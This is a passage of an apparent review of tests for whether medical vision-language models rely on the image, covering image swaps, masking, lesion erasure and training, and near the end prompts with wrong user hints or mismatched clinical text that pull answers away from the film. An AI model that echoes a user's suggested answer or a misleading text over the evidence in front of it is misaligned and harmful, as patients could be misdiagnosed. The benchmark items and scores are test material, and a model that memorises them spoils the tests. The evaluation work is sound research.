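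The opposite habit, answering "No", raises accuracy on the report sentences, because "No" is the right answer for 576 of the 696. Gemma and Qwen beat the text-only control on these sentences by about 29 points in accuracy but by less than 1 point in balanced accuracy, so almost all of their lead in accuracy came from saying "No" more often.

The film does help on questions whose answer depends on it. On the 1,976 such questions, the four models that use the image had a balanced accuracy of 57.4–66.0%, compared with 53.0% for the control. All four differences are statistically significant, but those for Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 are under 10 percentage points.

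### Swapping the film when the model also has the report

The audit supplied no clinical text apart from the report sentences in its questions. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a swap when the model has the whole radiology report. They asked MedGemma-27B 14 questions about each of 3,199 films, then replaced the film with one from another examination, nearly always of the same patient, and asked again without changing the report, if there was one.

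The model changed its answer in 20.94% of trials without the report and in 4.26% with it. These percentages count all answers, right or wrong, so they are not directly comparable with an OFR.

With the report present, the model also changed its answers about as often whether or not the new film had a different label. In a run with a slightly different prompt, it changed 4.30% of its answers when the label for the finding changed and 4.81% when the label stayed the same. The difference, which is the nearest equivalent to the swap premium, is about zero. Warning the model that the report might be wrong had no clear effect either.

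The film still had some influence. In that run, swapping it typically shifted the odds between "yes" and "no" by a factor of about two with the report and about ten without it, but this was usually not enough to change the answer.

A model that follows the report may still be right. The study's labels come from the reports, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues cannot say how often the model was wrong about an X-ray. But an answer copied from the report is of little use to someone who wants a second reading.

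### Hiding the region a radiologist marked

For the 452 questions with a box, Lotfinia and colleagues painted the box black and measured the percentage of correct "Yes" answers that changed, which they call the causal grounding rate. A model might also change its answer because a black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray, so they placed one of the same size elsewhere as a control.

They tried two places for the control. The first was the corner of the film farthest from the box, which is an easy control because a corner often contains little that is relevant to the question. The second was the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest. In 119 cases the mirrored rectangle would have overlapped the box, so they moved it along the same side, and in 11 cases they had to use a corner.

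| System | Marked region hidden | Far corner hidden | Mirrored or nearby region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

The table gives the share of correct answers that changed. For all four systems, hiding the marked region changed more answers than hiding either control region, so the location of the hidden region matters. For Qwen, the difference shrinks to 4.0 points with the mirrored control, and its interval almost reaches zero.

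The mirrored control may be too strict. Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) usually affects both sides, so the mirrored rectangle can hide real evidence. The multimodal systems kept only 42.4–66.7% of their correct edema answers with the mirrored rectangle, compared with 72.7–88.1% with the corner rectangle. The fairest estimate of the effect probably lies between those from the two controls.

The RAD-DINO classifiers had the highest premium under the swaps, yet hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of their correct answers. Because these classifiers receive no text, the unchanged answers must have depended on something elsewhere in the film or on a built-in lean towards "Yes", not on the wording of the question. The same may be true of a VLM whose answer stays the same when the rectangle covers the region, so a low grounding rate does not prove that it answered from the text.

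#### Results by finding, and the trouble with the boxes

Results vary as much between findings here as they do under the swaps. MedGemma-1.5 changed 69.7% of its correct answers on edema, but no image user changed more than 4.0% on lung opacity. On effusion, Gemma changed 2 of its 34 correct answers, MedGemma-1.5 3 of 34, and Qwen 7 of 28. The models can't be compared on pneumothorax because Gemma and Qwen had only three correct answers between them.

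These rates depend on the boxes being in the right place, and many are not. Two radiologists rated a sample of 120 boxes, 15 for each finding. One judged that 58 covered the finding's main location, the other judged that 47 did, and they agreed on only 40. Neither rated more than one of the 15 edema boxes as accurate, so MedGemma-1.5's 69.7% for edema, the highest rate among findings with a reasonable number of answers, is also the least trustworthy. For effusion, they accepted 7 and 6 of the 15 boxes. In many of the effusion films, some of the fluid probably remained visible beside the box.

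Some findings also have several boxes on one film, but the rectangle covers only one at a time. On the 276 questions with a single box, the rate rises from 29.8% to 37.6% for Gemma but falls from 17.5% to 13.3% for Qwen.

Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is the best case for comparing systems because both radiologists accepted all 15 boxes. Hiding the heart changed 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers, 35.1% of MedGemma-1.5's, 3.0% of Qwen's and 1.0% of the classifiers'. Qwen still answered that the heart was enlarged in 96 of 99 cases when a black rectangle covered it.

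Gemma's answers also changed far more often on films taken from behind the patient (72.1%) than on films taken from the front (21.0%). Films taken from the front mostly come from portable machines at the bedsides of sicker patients, so the lower rate there would be worrying. However, the comparison does not adjust for the different mixes of findings in the two groups.

### Why high confidence does not mean the model used the film

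Some systems show the probability behind a "Yes", and a clinician could easily take 99% as a sign that the answer came from the image. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the average confidence of correct answers that changed when they hid the marked region with that of correct answers that did not. Confidence was lower for the answers that changed in all four systems that used the image: 97.9% against 99.7% for Gemma, 95.0% against 99.7% for MedGemma-1.5, 82.3% against 93.5% for Qwen, and 68.7% against 91.2% for the classifiers.

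The team did not test these differences statistically, and part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a small shift can change an answer held at 55%, while one held at 99.9% needs a large shift. For these reasons, the result rules out treating high confidence as evidence of grounding but doesn't make it a warning sign. LLaVA-Med-7B is a clearer example of high confidence without grounding. Its constant "Yes" had an average confidence of 99.0% on the marked findings, and its wrong answers across the whole question set averaged 98.0%.

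Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, found something similar in seven VLMs on three sets of yes/no questions. When a random image from the same set replaced the real one, 61.9% of the answers stayed the same and average confidence rose from 87.1% to 90.1%. The rise could be reasonable, because a random medical image usually lacks the finding in question, and may not even show the right organ, so a confident "No" can be correct. The share of "yes" answers fell from 48.7% to 29.4%, which fits this explanation. But the explanation doesn't apply when there is no image at all, and average confidence was still 79.0% in that case.

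They also built an error detector from these changes. It records how the probabilities of "yes" and "no" shift when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred, and a logistic regression uses the shifts to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The detector outperformed methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree, with an average area under the curve of 0.736 compared with 0.555–0.575. However, the regression needs labelled examples, and it predicts whether an answer is wrong, not whether it is based on the image.

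Removing a mammogram can make a model more confident in its answer. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 on the real image to 95 on a blank or missing one, while its confidence in the correct label fell to 10 or less. Felizzi and colleagues found that a model's firmness under questioning is no better a guide to whether its answer rests on the image. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) proposes scoring models on whether their confidence drops when a substituted image turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

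### Radiologists under the same rectangle

A grounding rate of 30% is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Two radiologists answered the same questions on 200 films, half of them with the finding, and were right on 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored 50.0–73.0%. The radiologists saw the films at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, which may explain some of the gap. The main weakness of the systems that used the image was false alarms. They answered "Yes" on 40–49% of the films without the finding.

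The radiologists were not given the swap test. But since the premium is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, readers with these scores would have premiums of about 72 and 64. It is more sensible to compare the systems' 22.7 to 41.8 with those figures than with a perfect 100, especially as the labels are generated from reports by software and are sometimes wrong.

Surprisingly, when rectangles hid the marked region, radiologist T.T.N. changed 38.4% of correct answers and radiologist L.A. only 13.3%, while the three multimodal systems that used the image fell between them at 20.5–27.7%. The radiologists were told to give their best judgement from the rest of the film, and L.A. evidently found enough there. On the 50 films whose boxes T.T.N. considered accurate, the rates rose to 62.2% for T.T.N. and 24.4% for L.A. but stayed at 18.9–35.9% for the systems.

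On a second set of 80 films, L.A. changed none of 47 correct answers when the marked region was hidden. A text-only model also changes none. Nobody would conclude from this that L.A. had answered without looking at the films. This is a good reason to define the categories by swapping the patient, as the current version of the paper does, rather than by hiding the marked region.

All 80 films in that second set show the finding, so whichever system answers "Yes" most often gets the highest accuracy. This makes the comparison with radiologists misleading. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%, the text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8%, and the majority vote of three radiologists scored 76.3%.

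L.A. and T.T.N. also tried to explain 22 confident errors by Gemma and the classifiers, using categories such as "ambiguous case" and "clear model failure". They chose the same category for only 7.

### What else a swap or a rectangle changes

Lotfinia and colleagues chose the replacement films by label alone, so the patient, the view, the other findings and the tubes and wires can all change along with the finding. A model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax will therefore often pass the opposite-label swap. The premium shows that an answer depends on something in the film that correlates with the label. As Gurram and colleagues point out, swapping the whole image cannot show whether the answer depends on the visible evidence for the finding.

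A swap can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model still answers "Yes" for a film without an effusion, it may have relied on its prior despite a clear view of the lung, or it may have misread the film. The two failures need different remedies, but the premium is the same for both.

The MedGemma models were trained on the same collection that supplied the main question set, so they may have seen some of the films before, which makes the results somewhat less certain. The audit asked only yes/no questions and did not test treatment instructions.

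The wording of a question can matter more than the image. When the team shortened the question to "Is pneumonia present? Yes or No.", LLaVA-Med-7B mostly returned nothing. The software extracted only a few answers, all "No", from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". A hospital system that keeps only the first recognisable word would have recorded each as a negative finding.

Hiding the region with a black rectangle creates a different problem, because ordinary X-rays don't contain one. The control rectangles measure how much a black patch disturbs a model in general, but a patch over the heart may be more unusual input for the model than a patch in the corner. Lotfinia and colleagues note that a more faithful test would use X-rays edited to remove the finding but still look ordinary.

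## Erasing the lesion and leaving the rest

In late 2026, Gurram and colleagues edited images for a test set named MedScope-Bench. Where an expert had outlined a lesion, such as a bowel polyp or a brain tumour, they used software to paint over it with matching tissue. Unlike a patient swap, an erasure keeps the same patient, anatomy and instruments in view, so if the model still reports the lesion, its answer probably depended on something other than the lesion.

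### One question, several versions of the image

The main test has 507 cases, 219 of which show a lesion, from public collections of colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. Each case has one fixed question, for example "Is there a polyp in this image?" The model can answer it, refer the case because it cannot decide, or request a better image.

| Version | What the model receives | Right response | What the right response rules out |
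|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The lesion, unedited | Present | Never reporting the finding |
| Erased | The same image with the lesion painted out | Absent | Answering from the question or the surrounding anatomy |
| Control edit | The lesion intact, with a patch of the same shape painted elsewhere | Present | Answering "absent" to any edited image |
| Lesion-free | An unedited image of the same type without a lesion | Absent | Answering "absent" only when an image looks edited |
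| Blank | A uniform grey image | Request for a better image | Answering from the question alone |

The painting tool was LaMa, an inpainting program that fills a hole in a picture to blend with its surroundings. Inpainting leaves traces, and a small network trained to find them separated control-edited from unedited images with an area under the curve of 0.826. A VLM that had learned to recognise the same traces could answer "absent" for every edited image and appear to detect that the lesion was missing. The control edit exposes this because the lesion is still there, so "absent" is wrong.

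### The evidence sensitivity gap

A model denies a finding if it answers "absent" or refers the case. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) compares how often it does so after the two edits:

ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control-edited images denied

Suppose a model denies the finding on 60 of 100 erased images and on 12 of 100 control-edited ones. Its ESG is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. Like the swap premium, the ESG subtracts the changes that should not happen from those that should.

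A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero here too. Always reporting the finding gives 0 − 0, and always answering "absent" gives 1 − 1. A model that responds only to the presence of an edit also gets 1 − 1 = 0, because it denies the finding after both edits. A model scores 1 only if it denies the finding in every image where the lesion is erased and in none where it is intact.

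Very different models can have the same ESG. A model that answers "no" for all 100 erased lesions but misses 52 of the 100 intact ones also scores 0.48. Gurram and colleagues therefore report beside every ESG the share of lesion images answered correctly, counting originals and control edits together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, reported only 5.5% of erased lesions, far fewer than any commercial model, but it was correct on just 14.4% of the lesion images. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) similarly treats a larger gap between original and altered images as meaningful only if accuracy on the originals holds up.

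### Results for nine commercial models

| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions still reported | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
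| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

Each of the nine models was correct on 82.9–88.8% of the lesion images but reported the finding on 41.1–61.6% of the images with the lesion erased. Testing only the intact images would not have revealed this. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest accuracy in the table and reported the finding on 58.9% of the erased images, while Gemini 4 Argon was 1.4 percentage points less accurate and reported it on 41.1%.

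The question alone did not produce these answers, since none of the models reported a finding on a blank image. That is a better result than in the Mirage study, perhaps because these questions contained no patient story and the instructions allowed the models to ask for a better image. The models reported findings only when they had an image of the right kind. Gurram and colleagues could not identify what in the image prompted these reports. It could have been the surrounding tissue, an instrument in view, remains of the lesion or the edit itself.

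The models reported findings less often on unedited lesion-free images, at 9.0–30.9%. This comparison is somewhat imprecise because the lesion-free images do not always show the same body part as the lesion images. Some lesion-free images may also be mislabeled, since at least seven of the nine models reported a finding on 26 of the 288.

Results also differ by type of image. The team ran most of its further tests on three of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The ESGs of these models were 0.69, 0.57 and 0.40 in colonoscopy, but 0.20, −0.05 and 0.15 on chest X-rays. On a second set of chest X-rays, with 36 lesions, all three were between 0 and 0.09. In that second set, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the finding on 63.9% of the erased X-rays and 65.3% of those with the lesion intact, so the erasure made almost no difference. The samples are small, and the specialist readings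 below suggest that the erasures on chest X-rays were often imperfect.

### Question wording, warnings and settings

About half of the lesion cases had a generic question, such as "Is there an abnormality?" A "yes" to that question may be correct after the erasure if the image shows some other abnormality. The models reported a finding on 44.8–70.5% of erased images when the question was generic and on 37.7–53.5% when it named the finding. The difference was larger in colonoscopy. On average, the nine models reported 52.4% of the erased polyps when the question was generic and 26.9% when it asked about a polyp, though only 24 cases had the specific question.

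Questions about a specific finding show more clearly how often a model reports an erased lesion, because a different abnormality in the image cannot make "yes" the correct answer to "Is there a polyp?" On these questions, even the model with the fewest false reports said that more than a third of the erased lesions were present.

To see whether a warning would help, the team tried several changes with the three models on 150 of the cases. The table gives the share of erased lesions that each model still reported.

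| Condition | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 41.2% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Warning that the finding may be absent | 42.6% | 44.1% | 47.1% |
| The warning plus four solved examples | 36.8% | 52.9% | 38.2% |
| Highest reasoning setting | 39.7% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Highest image resolution | 38.2% | not available | 51.5% |
| Short prompt, no zoom or contrast tools | 52.9% | 38.2% | 66.2% |

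No condition brought any model's rate below 36.8%. The warning that reporting something not visible was a serious error did not lower Gemini's rate at all. More reasoning did not clearly change the rate for any of the three models. The solved examples helped GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Opus 5.5 did best with the short prompt, so no prompt was clearly best for all three. With about 70 lesions per condition, much of the variation could be noise.

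The problem also appears in free-text descriptions. For 36 cases, the team asked the models to "describe any abnormal findings in this image" and had a language model check each description for the finding. The three models mentioned it for 69.4–86.1% of the original images and for 38.9–52.8% of the images with the finding erased.

Another possible fix is to process the output afterwards, for example by accepting "yes" only above some probability. Gurram and colleagues show that this has a limit. If S stands for the outputs that a rule works from, such as the answer probabilities, then

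ESG of the rule ≤ max over A of |P(S in A, erased) − P(S in A, control edit)|

where A is any set of output values. In other words, a rule cannot separate erased from control-edited images better than the outputs already do. Suppose that a "yes" probability above 0.7 occurs on 80% of control-edited images and 50% of erased ones, and that no other way of dividing the outputs separates them better. No threshold can then give an ESG above 0.30. Referring more cases may still avoid some costly errors, but it doesn't make the answer depend more on the lesion.

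### What specialists saw in the erased images

All of this assumes that the erased lesions are gone. A radiologist with 8 years of practice and a gastroenterologist with 20 checked a sample without knowing which images had been edited. The gastroenterologist, who judged the colonoscopy images, is a co-author of the paper. Of 36 erasures made with LaMa, the specialists still saw the finding on 16 and accepted 20 as free of it, 15 of those with an explicit "no".

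The team decided in advance that the erasures would pass only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of images in which specialists called the lesion present was at or below 10%. With 36 images, that meant specialists could not call the lesion present in any of them. The erasures clearly failed. Erasures made with a different tool, Stable Diffusion, did no better, as specialists called the lesion present in 17 of 36 images.

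Some of the 16 may be mistakes by the readers, since the radiologist also saw the finding on 5 of 29 unedited lesion-free images. But filling in only the area inside a lesion's outline can also leave real evidence behind, such as the tissue a brain tumour has pushed aside or the shadow a breast mass can cast on ultrasound.

The models' answers depended on whether the specialist had accepted the erasure:

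| Specialist's verdict on the image | Images | Finding reported, nine models together |
|---|---|---|
| Erased, finding still present | 16 | 64.6% |
| Erased, accepted as free of the finding | 20 | 43.3% (95% interval 31.7–56.1) |
| Unedited, confirmed lesion-free | 31 | 15.8% |

Bad erasures therefore don't fully explain the persistence. But the headline figure of 41.1–61.6% isn't an error rate, because the specialist also still saw the finding in some of the erased images. The nine models gave 324 answers about these 36 images and reported the finding in 171 of them. The specialist agreed with 93 of those reports but not with the other 78, which make up 24% of all the answers.

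The 43.3% is the better guide to how often models report a lesion that is no longer visible, but it comes from 20 images with one reader each, and the true rate could easily be lower. In an earlier round with two trainee physicians, neither saw the finding on 10 of the erased images, and the models reported it on 26% of those. The interval ran from 10% to 42%, so that round missed the team's threshold, which required a lower limit above 20%. The specialist round met the same threshold, which the team set for that round after the radiologist had finished reading but before scoring the models.

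The specialists' answers also give some idea of what a good ESG is. They denied the finding on 20 of 36 LaMa erasures and on 3 of 36 control edits made with the same tool, for an ESG of 0.47, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's. The comparison is rough because the specialists' erased and control-edited images came from different cases, but it suggests that much of the gap between the best commercial model and a perfect 1 comes from the erasures.

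### Training a model on erased images

Gurram and colleagues also trained a model, MedScope-4B, to respond to the missing lesion. It starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and learns from erased, control-edited, lesion-free and deliberately degraded images. Its training images can differ only in the lesion region, whereas CORAL's training compared whole images.

On the main test, MedScope-4B reported 9.6% of erased lesions and had an ESG of 0.758, compared with 42.0% and 0.338 for its starting model. It was correct on 84.9% of lesion images, about the same as the commercial models. The gain came from training on the edited images. After the first stage of training, models trained with them averaged an ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for models trained without them. Adding ordinary lesion-free images until "absent" was an equally common answer gave an ESG of 0.215, so the improvement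 did not come from "absent" being a more frequent answer in training.

An ESG well above the specialists' 0.47 is a little suspicious, though. On the 16 erased images where a specialist still saw the finding, MedScope-4B reported it on only 3. The model may be ruling out the finding despite evidence that remains in the image, or it may have learned to detect an edit at the site of a lesion.

#### Does it detect the lesion or the edit?

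The team tested this on 143 lesions that the model had found in the original images, using the version from the first training stage.

| What LaMa did to the image | Finding denied |
|---|---|
| Filled a patch far from the lesion | 4.2% |
| Filled a ring around the intact lesion | 7.7% |
| Erased the lesion, after which the team pasted it back | 7.0% |
| Erased half of the lesion | 19.6% |
| Erased all of the lesion | 86.7% |

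The answers mostly followed how much of the lesion was erased. A model that reacted only to editing near the lesion would have denied the finding almost as often in the second and third rows as in the last.

Results were worse with unfamiliar tools. With TELEA, an inpainting method from 2004 that the training did not use, the same model called 20.3% of intact lesions absent after a ring edit and 12.6% after a distant one. The full MedScope-4B had an ESG of 0.664 with TELEA and 0.640 with Stable Diffusion, compared with 0.752 with LaMa on the same cases. It also reported erased lesions as present in 16.2% of the cases where the edits were hardest to detect and 2.8% of the rest. Either traces of the edits help the model answer "absent", or the less visible edits leave more of the lesion behind, but the study can't separate these explanations.

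Control edits matter in training as well as in testing. A version trained without them reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent after a TELEA edit elsewhere in the image, and adding them to training reduced this to 16.0%. The two versions had similar ESGs, 0.708 and 0.744, on the LaMa images of the main test, so testing only with LaMa, the tool used in training, would have hidden most of the problem.

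Commercial models react to edits too. Gemini 4 Argon still reported 32.8% of lesions after LaMa had erased them, but only 8.8% after TELEA had. Its ESG rose only from 0.536 to 0.560. Most of the drop in reported lesions must have been a response to the altered look of the image, because a better response to the missing lesion would have raised the ESG much more. Anyone who tested only with TELEA and without the control edit would have concluded that Gemini almost always notices when a lesion is gone.

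### Pairs of images that nobody edited

The more important test is whether the training helps on real images, since doctors don't use erased ones. Colonoscopy videos allow this test because they show the same patient's bowel with and without a polyp in view. The team took 103 such pairs of frames from the REAL-Colon collection and asked "Is there a polyp in this image?" about each frame. The natural ESG is the share of polyp-free frames that got the answer "no" minus the share of polyp frames that got the same answer.

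MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as its starting model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466, Claude Opus 5.5 0.447 and GPT-6 Astra 0.320. MedScope-4B reported a polyp in only 2 of the 103 polyp-free frames, but it also reported only 36 of the 103 real polyps.

The team trained further versions with erased and control-edited images, with unedited colonoscopy pairs, or with both, to find out what each kind of image contributes.

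| Training images | ESG on erased lesions | Natural ESG on unedited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edited images only | 0.735 | 0.223 |
| Unedited pairs only | 0.260 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

With neither kind of training, the natural ESG was 0.214. Each kind improved the score on its own kind of test and did little for the other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use ESG to choose a model, because a high ESG on edited images did not mean that the model could tell a real frame with a polyp from a real frame without one. The two frames in an unedited pair also differ in view and lighting, and a "polyp-free" frame may contain a small polyp that nobody marked, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

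After seeing the first result on unedited pairs, the team built MedScope-4B-N, which adds unedited colonoscopy frames and chest films to the training. On 116 pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training images, the new model had a natural ESG of 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B. It also beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 0.526, could be due to chance.

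### How the trained model missed every pneumothorax

The team held out 316 cases from four other datasets until MedScope-4B's training was final. On these cases, the model reported 8.3% of erased lesions, against 31.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. But MedScope-4B was correct on only 47.6% of the lesion images, against 74.1% for Gemini, and its ESG was slightly lower, at 0.393 against 0.435. MedScope-4B-N was correct on more of the lesion images, at 60.7%, but it also reported more of the erased lesions, at 22.0%.

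Pneumothorax was the worst case. MedScope-4B answered "absent" on all 48 pneumothorax films in this set and on all 100 in another. The first stage of its training had included only four images of a pneumothorax, and "absent" was the right answer to 80% of the questions that named one. When the team asked "Is there an abnormality?" about 42 of the 48 films, the model answered "yes" on 35. It also answered "yes" on 28 of 48 films without a pneumothorax, so it had not really recognised the disease. Still, most of its answers about the same films changed with the question. Although the model had been trained to depend on the image, it had apparently learned to associate the word "pneumothorax" with the answer "absent".

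The model never reported a pneumothorax that had been erased, but this is not evidence that it relied on the image, because it also answered 0% of the pneumothorax films correctly and its ESG was 0. Adding films from 300 patients, half of them with a pneumothorax, to every stage of training raised detection to 53 of 100.

### Findings that are hard to erase

Erasure works only for findings that an outline can enclose. Gurram and colleagues left out 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings for this reason. On a small set of COVID-19 films with diffuse shadowing, MedScope-4B's ESG was only 0.05, which may be due more to the erasures than to the model. Filling in a pneumothorax may not remove it either, since radiologists recognise it partly by the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung. An effusion would probably be hard to erase too, because the software would have to draw a sharp costophrenic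 angle where the fluid had been.

For such findings, follow-up films of the same patient are an alternative. The team paired 183 chest films showing a pneumothorax, an effusion, a nodule or a mass with the nearest film of the same patient labelled as having no finding. The natural ESGs were low for every model: 0.109 for Gemini 4 Argon, 0.115 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.148 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.169 for MedScope-4B. Software assigned the labels from radiology reports, and nobody checked them against the films, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to wrong labels.

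## Changing the words and the expectation while the image stays fixed

When a finding is hard to erase from an image, an evaluator can leave the image unchanged and alter what the model expects to find in it by rewording the question, adding misleading clinical text, or choosing images in which the usual answer is wrong. The model fails if its answer follows the expectation even though the image plainly shows something else.

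### Taking the instrument's name out of the question

Questions about surgery often contain a strong hint. "What action is the bipolar performing?" names a tool that seals tissue with electric current, so "coagulating" is a good guess without the video frame. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of such questions for frames from keyhole gallbladder operations. The original names the instrument or structure. The reworded version uses a neutral word such as "tool" and identifies the object by a red box, an arrow, its position in the frame, or a description such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand". The correct answer stays the same, so a drop in accuracy suggests the model relied on the name.

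| Model | Untrained on surgery set, original | Untrained, reworded | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoChat | 18.2% | 16.4% | 62.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.1% | 24.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 23.1% | 22.7% | 71.2% | 63.2% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 77.6% | 73.9% |
| PitVQA-Net | not tested | not tested | 74.1% | 66.8% |

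Without fine-tuning, three of the four models lost between 0.4 and 3.4 points, and the fourth, PaliGemma2, gained 1.2. The scores were so low that these changes are weak evidence of any effect. After fine-tuning on the original wording, all five models lost between 3.7 and 8.0 points. Three of the eight question types contain no name to remove, so they are identical in both versions, and the overall drop probably understates the effect on the other five types.

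Removing the instrument's name lowered the fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision's scores more than removing the frame did. On questions about what an instrument is doing, the model scored 79.4 with both the frame and the name, 72.6 without the frame, and 29.7 without the name. On questions about which structure the instrument is acting on, the corresponding scores were 52.6, 47.8 and 36.9.

The 29.7 figure overstates the problem, because the model had never seen the reworded questions or the red boxes in training, and without the instrument's name it has to recognise the instrument before it can work out the action. The 72.6 figure has neither weakness, and it shows that the frame added less than 7 points when the question named the instrument.

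None of the questions asks for the next surgical action, which would be the closest thing to a true directive. The "action" questions ask what is happening now. Questions about the Critical View of Safety, the view of the anatomy a surgeon should have before cutting, don't mention an instrument, so the rewording does not apply to them. *SurgAtlas* (2026) includes next-step prediction, and a model trained on its data scored 34.6 on keyhole surgery and 36.1 on open surgery. A text-only control would be especially useful for such questions because operations follow a usual order, which makes some next steps likely even without seeing the frame.

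#### Stable answers to different phrasings

Another wording test rephrases the question without changing the information in it. Stable answers in this test are no better evidence that the model is using the image than stable answers to a repeated question. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that MedGemma-27B gave the same answer with and without the image 84–89% of the time, and suggests that the model's stability under paraphrase may partly reflect language priors.

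Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found a more extreme case. Of the eight models they tested on chest films with accompanying text, Qwen2-VL gave the most consistent answers across four phrasings of the question. But it scored 50%, the level of chance, when given the films alone.

### A wrong hint from a colleague

Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, used 945 cases from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine with one image and five options per case. Some questions ask only "What is the diagnosis?", while others come with a patient history. (The figures here are from the 2024 preprint, which has 1,014 cases including 69 longer ones. The 2026 version in *Nature Communications* has 1,090.)

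GPT-4V Turbo scored 63% with the image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone. Its accuracy rose steadily with the length of the text. On the shortest questions, it did no better with both than with the image alone, and on the longest, it did no better with both than with the text alone. People who took the quiz averaged 49% and did no better on cases with longer text. That comparison is imperfect, since cases with long histories may also have harder images.

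The team then took the 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague. Accuracy fell to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's option 68% of the time. A made-up patient history that pointed to a wrong disease reduced accuracy to 6.8%.

Accuracy started at 100% only because the team had selected cases the model got right. With five options, some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that would have changed on a second try anyway. But luck cannot explain why 68% of the answers matched the one option the colleague had named. The model sometimes rejected the suggestion, and in one such case it correctly identified a Becker's nevus, a type of pigmented birthmark, from the photograph.

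Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, added a sentence to the prompt in which the user states a preferred answer and how sure they are of it. When that answer was wrong, accuracy on 407 questions fell from 82.6% to 71.0% for GPT-4o, from 83.1% to 64.3% for MedGemma-4B and from 87.7% to 56.8% for Gemini. Adding a supporting reason invented by another model lowered GPT-4o's accuracy further, to 64.2%. Larger size alone did not reduce the effect, as the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL both lost 29.7 points when the wrong answer came without a reason.

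The same wrong opinion harmed the answers more when written in the style of a radiologist or a teaching physician than in the style of an internist or a researcher. Giving more weight to a radiologist is sensible in itself, but the image contradicted the opinion equally in all four styles.

### Pairing a film with another patient's text

Restrepo and colleagues tested what happens when a chest film conflicts with the text that accompanies it. They asked whether each of 1,000 films was abnormal, and half of them were. Each film came with text either from the same patient's record or from a patient with the opposite label.

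GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right on 83% of the films with the matching text, but on only 18% and 17% with the opposite text. All eight models scored between 17% and 34% with the opposite text, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores that low can only happen if the answers systematically follow the text.

The team also replaced the film and kept the text. GPT-5 then scored 82%, and the paper contrasts this small change with the collapse after a text swap. But both swaps produce the same kind of pair, a film with one label and a text with the other. The first score counts agreement with the film's label and the second counts agreement with the text's label. An 18% and an 82% are therefore the same result seen from two sides. (The paper also puts the share of Gemini's correct answers that the opposite text turned wrong at 66.0%. Its own accuracies imply about 80%, so it may have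 divided by all the films instead of only the correct ones.)

How serious this is depends on what the text contained, which the paper describes in some places as clinical history and in others as the radiology report. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 83% with the text alone, the same as with text and film together. That would be surprising if the text were only a line such as "shortness of breath". If it included a radiologist's findings, the models were copying from the kind of document that the labels came from.

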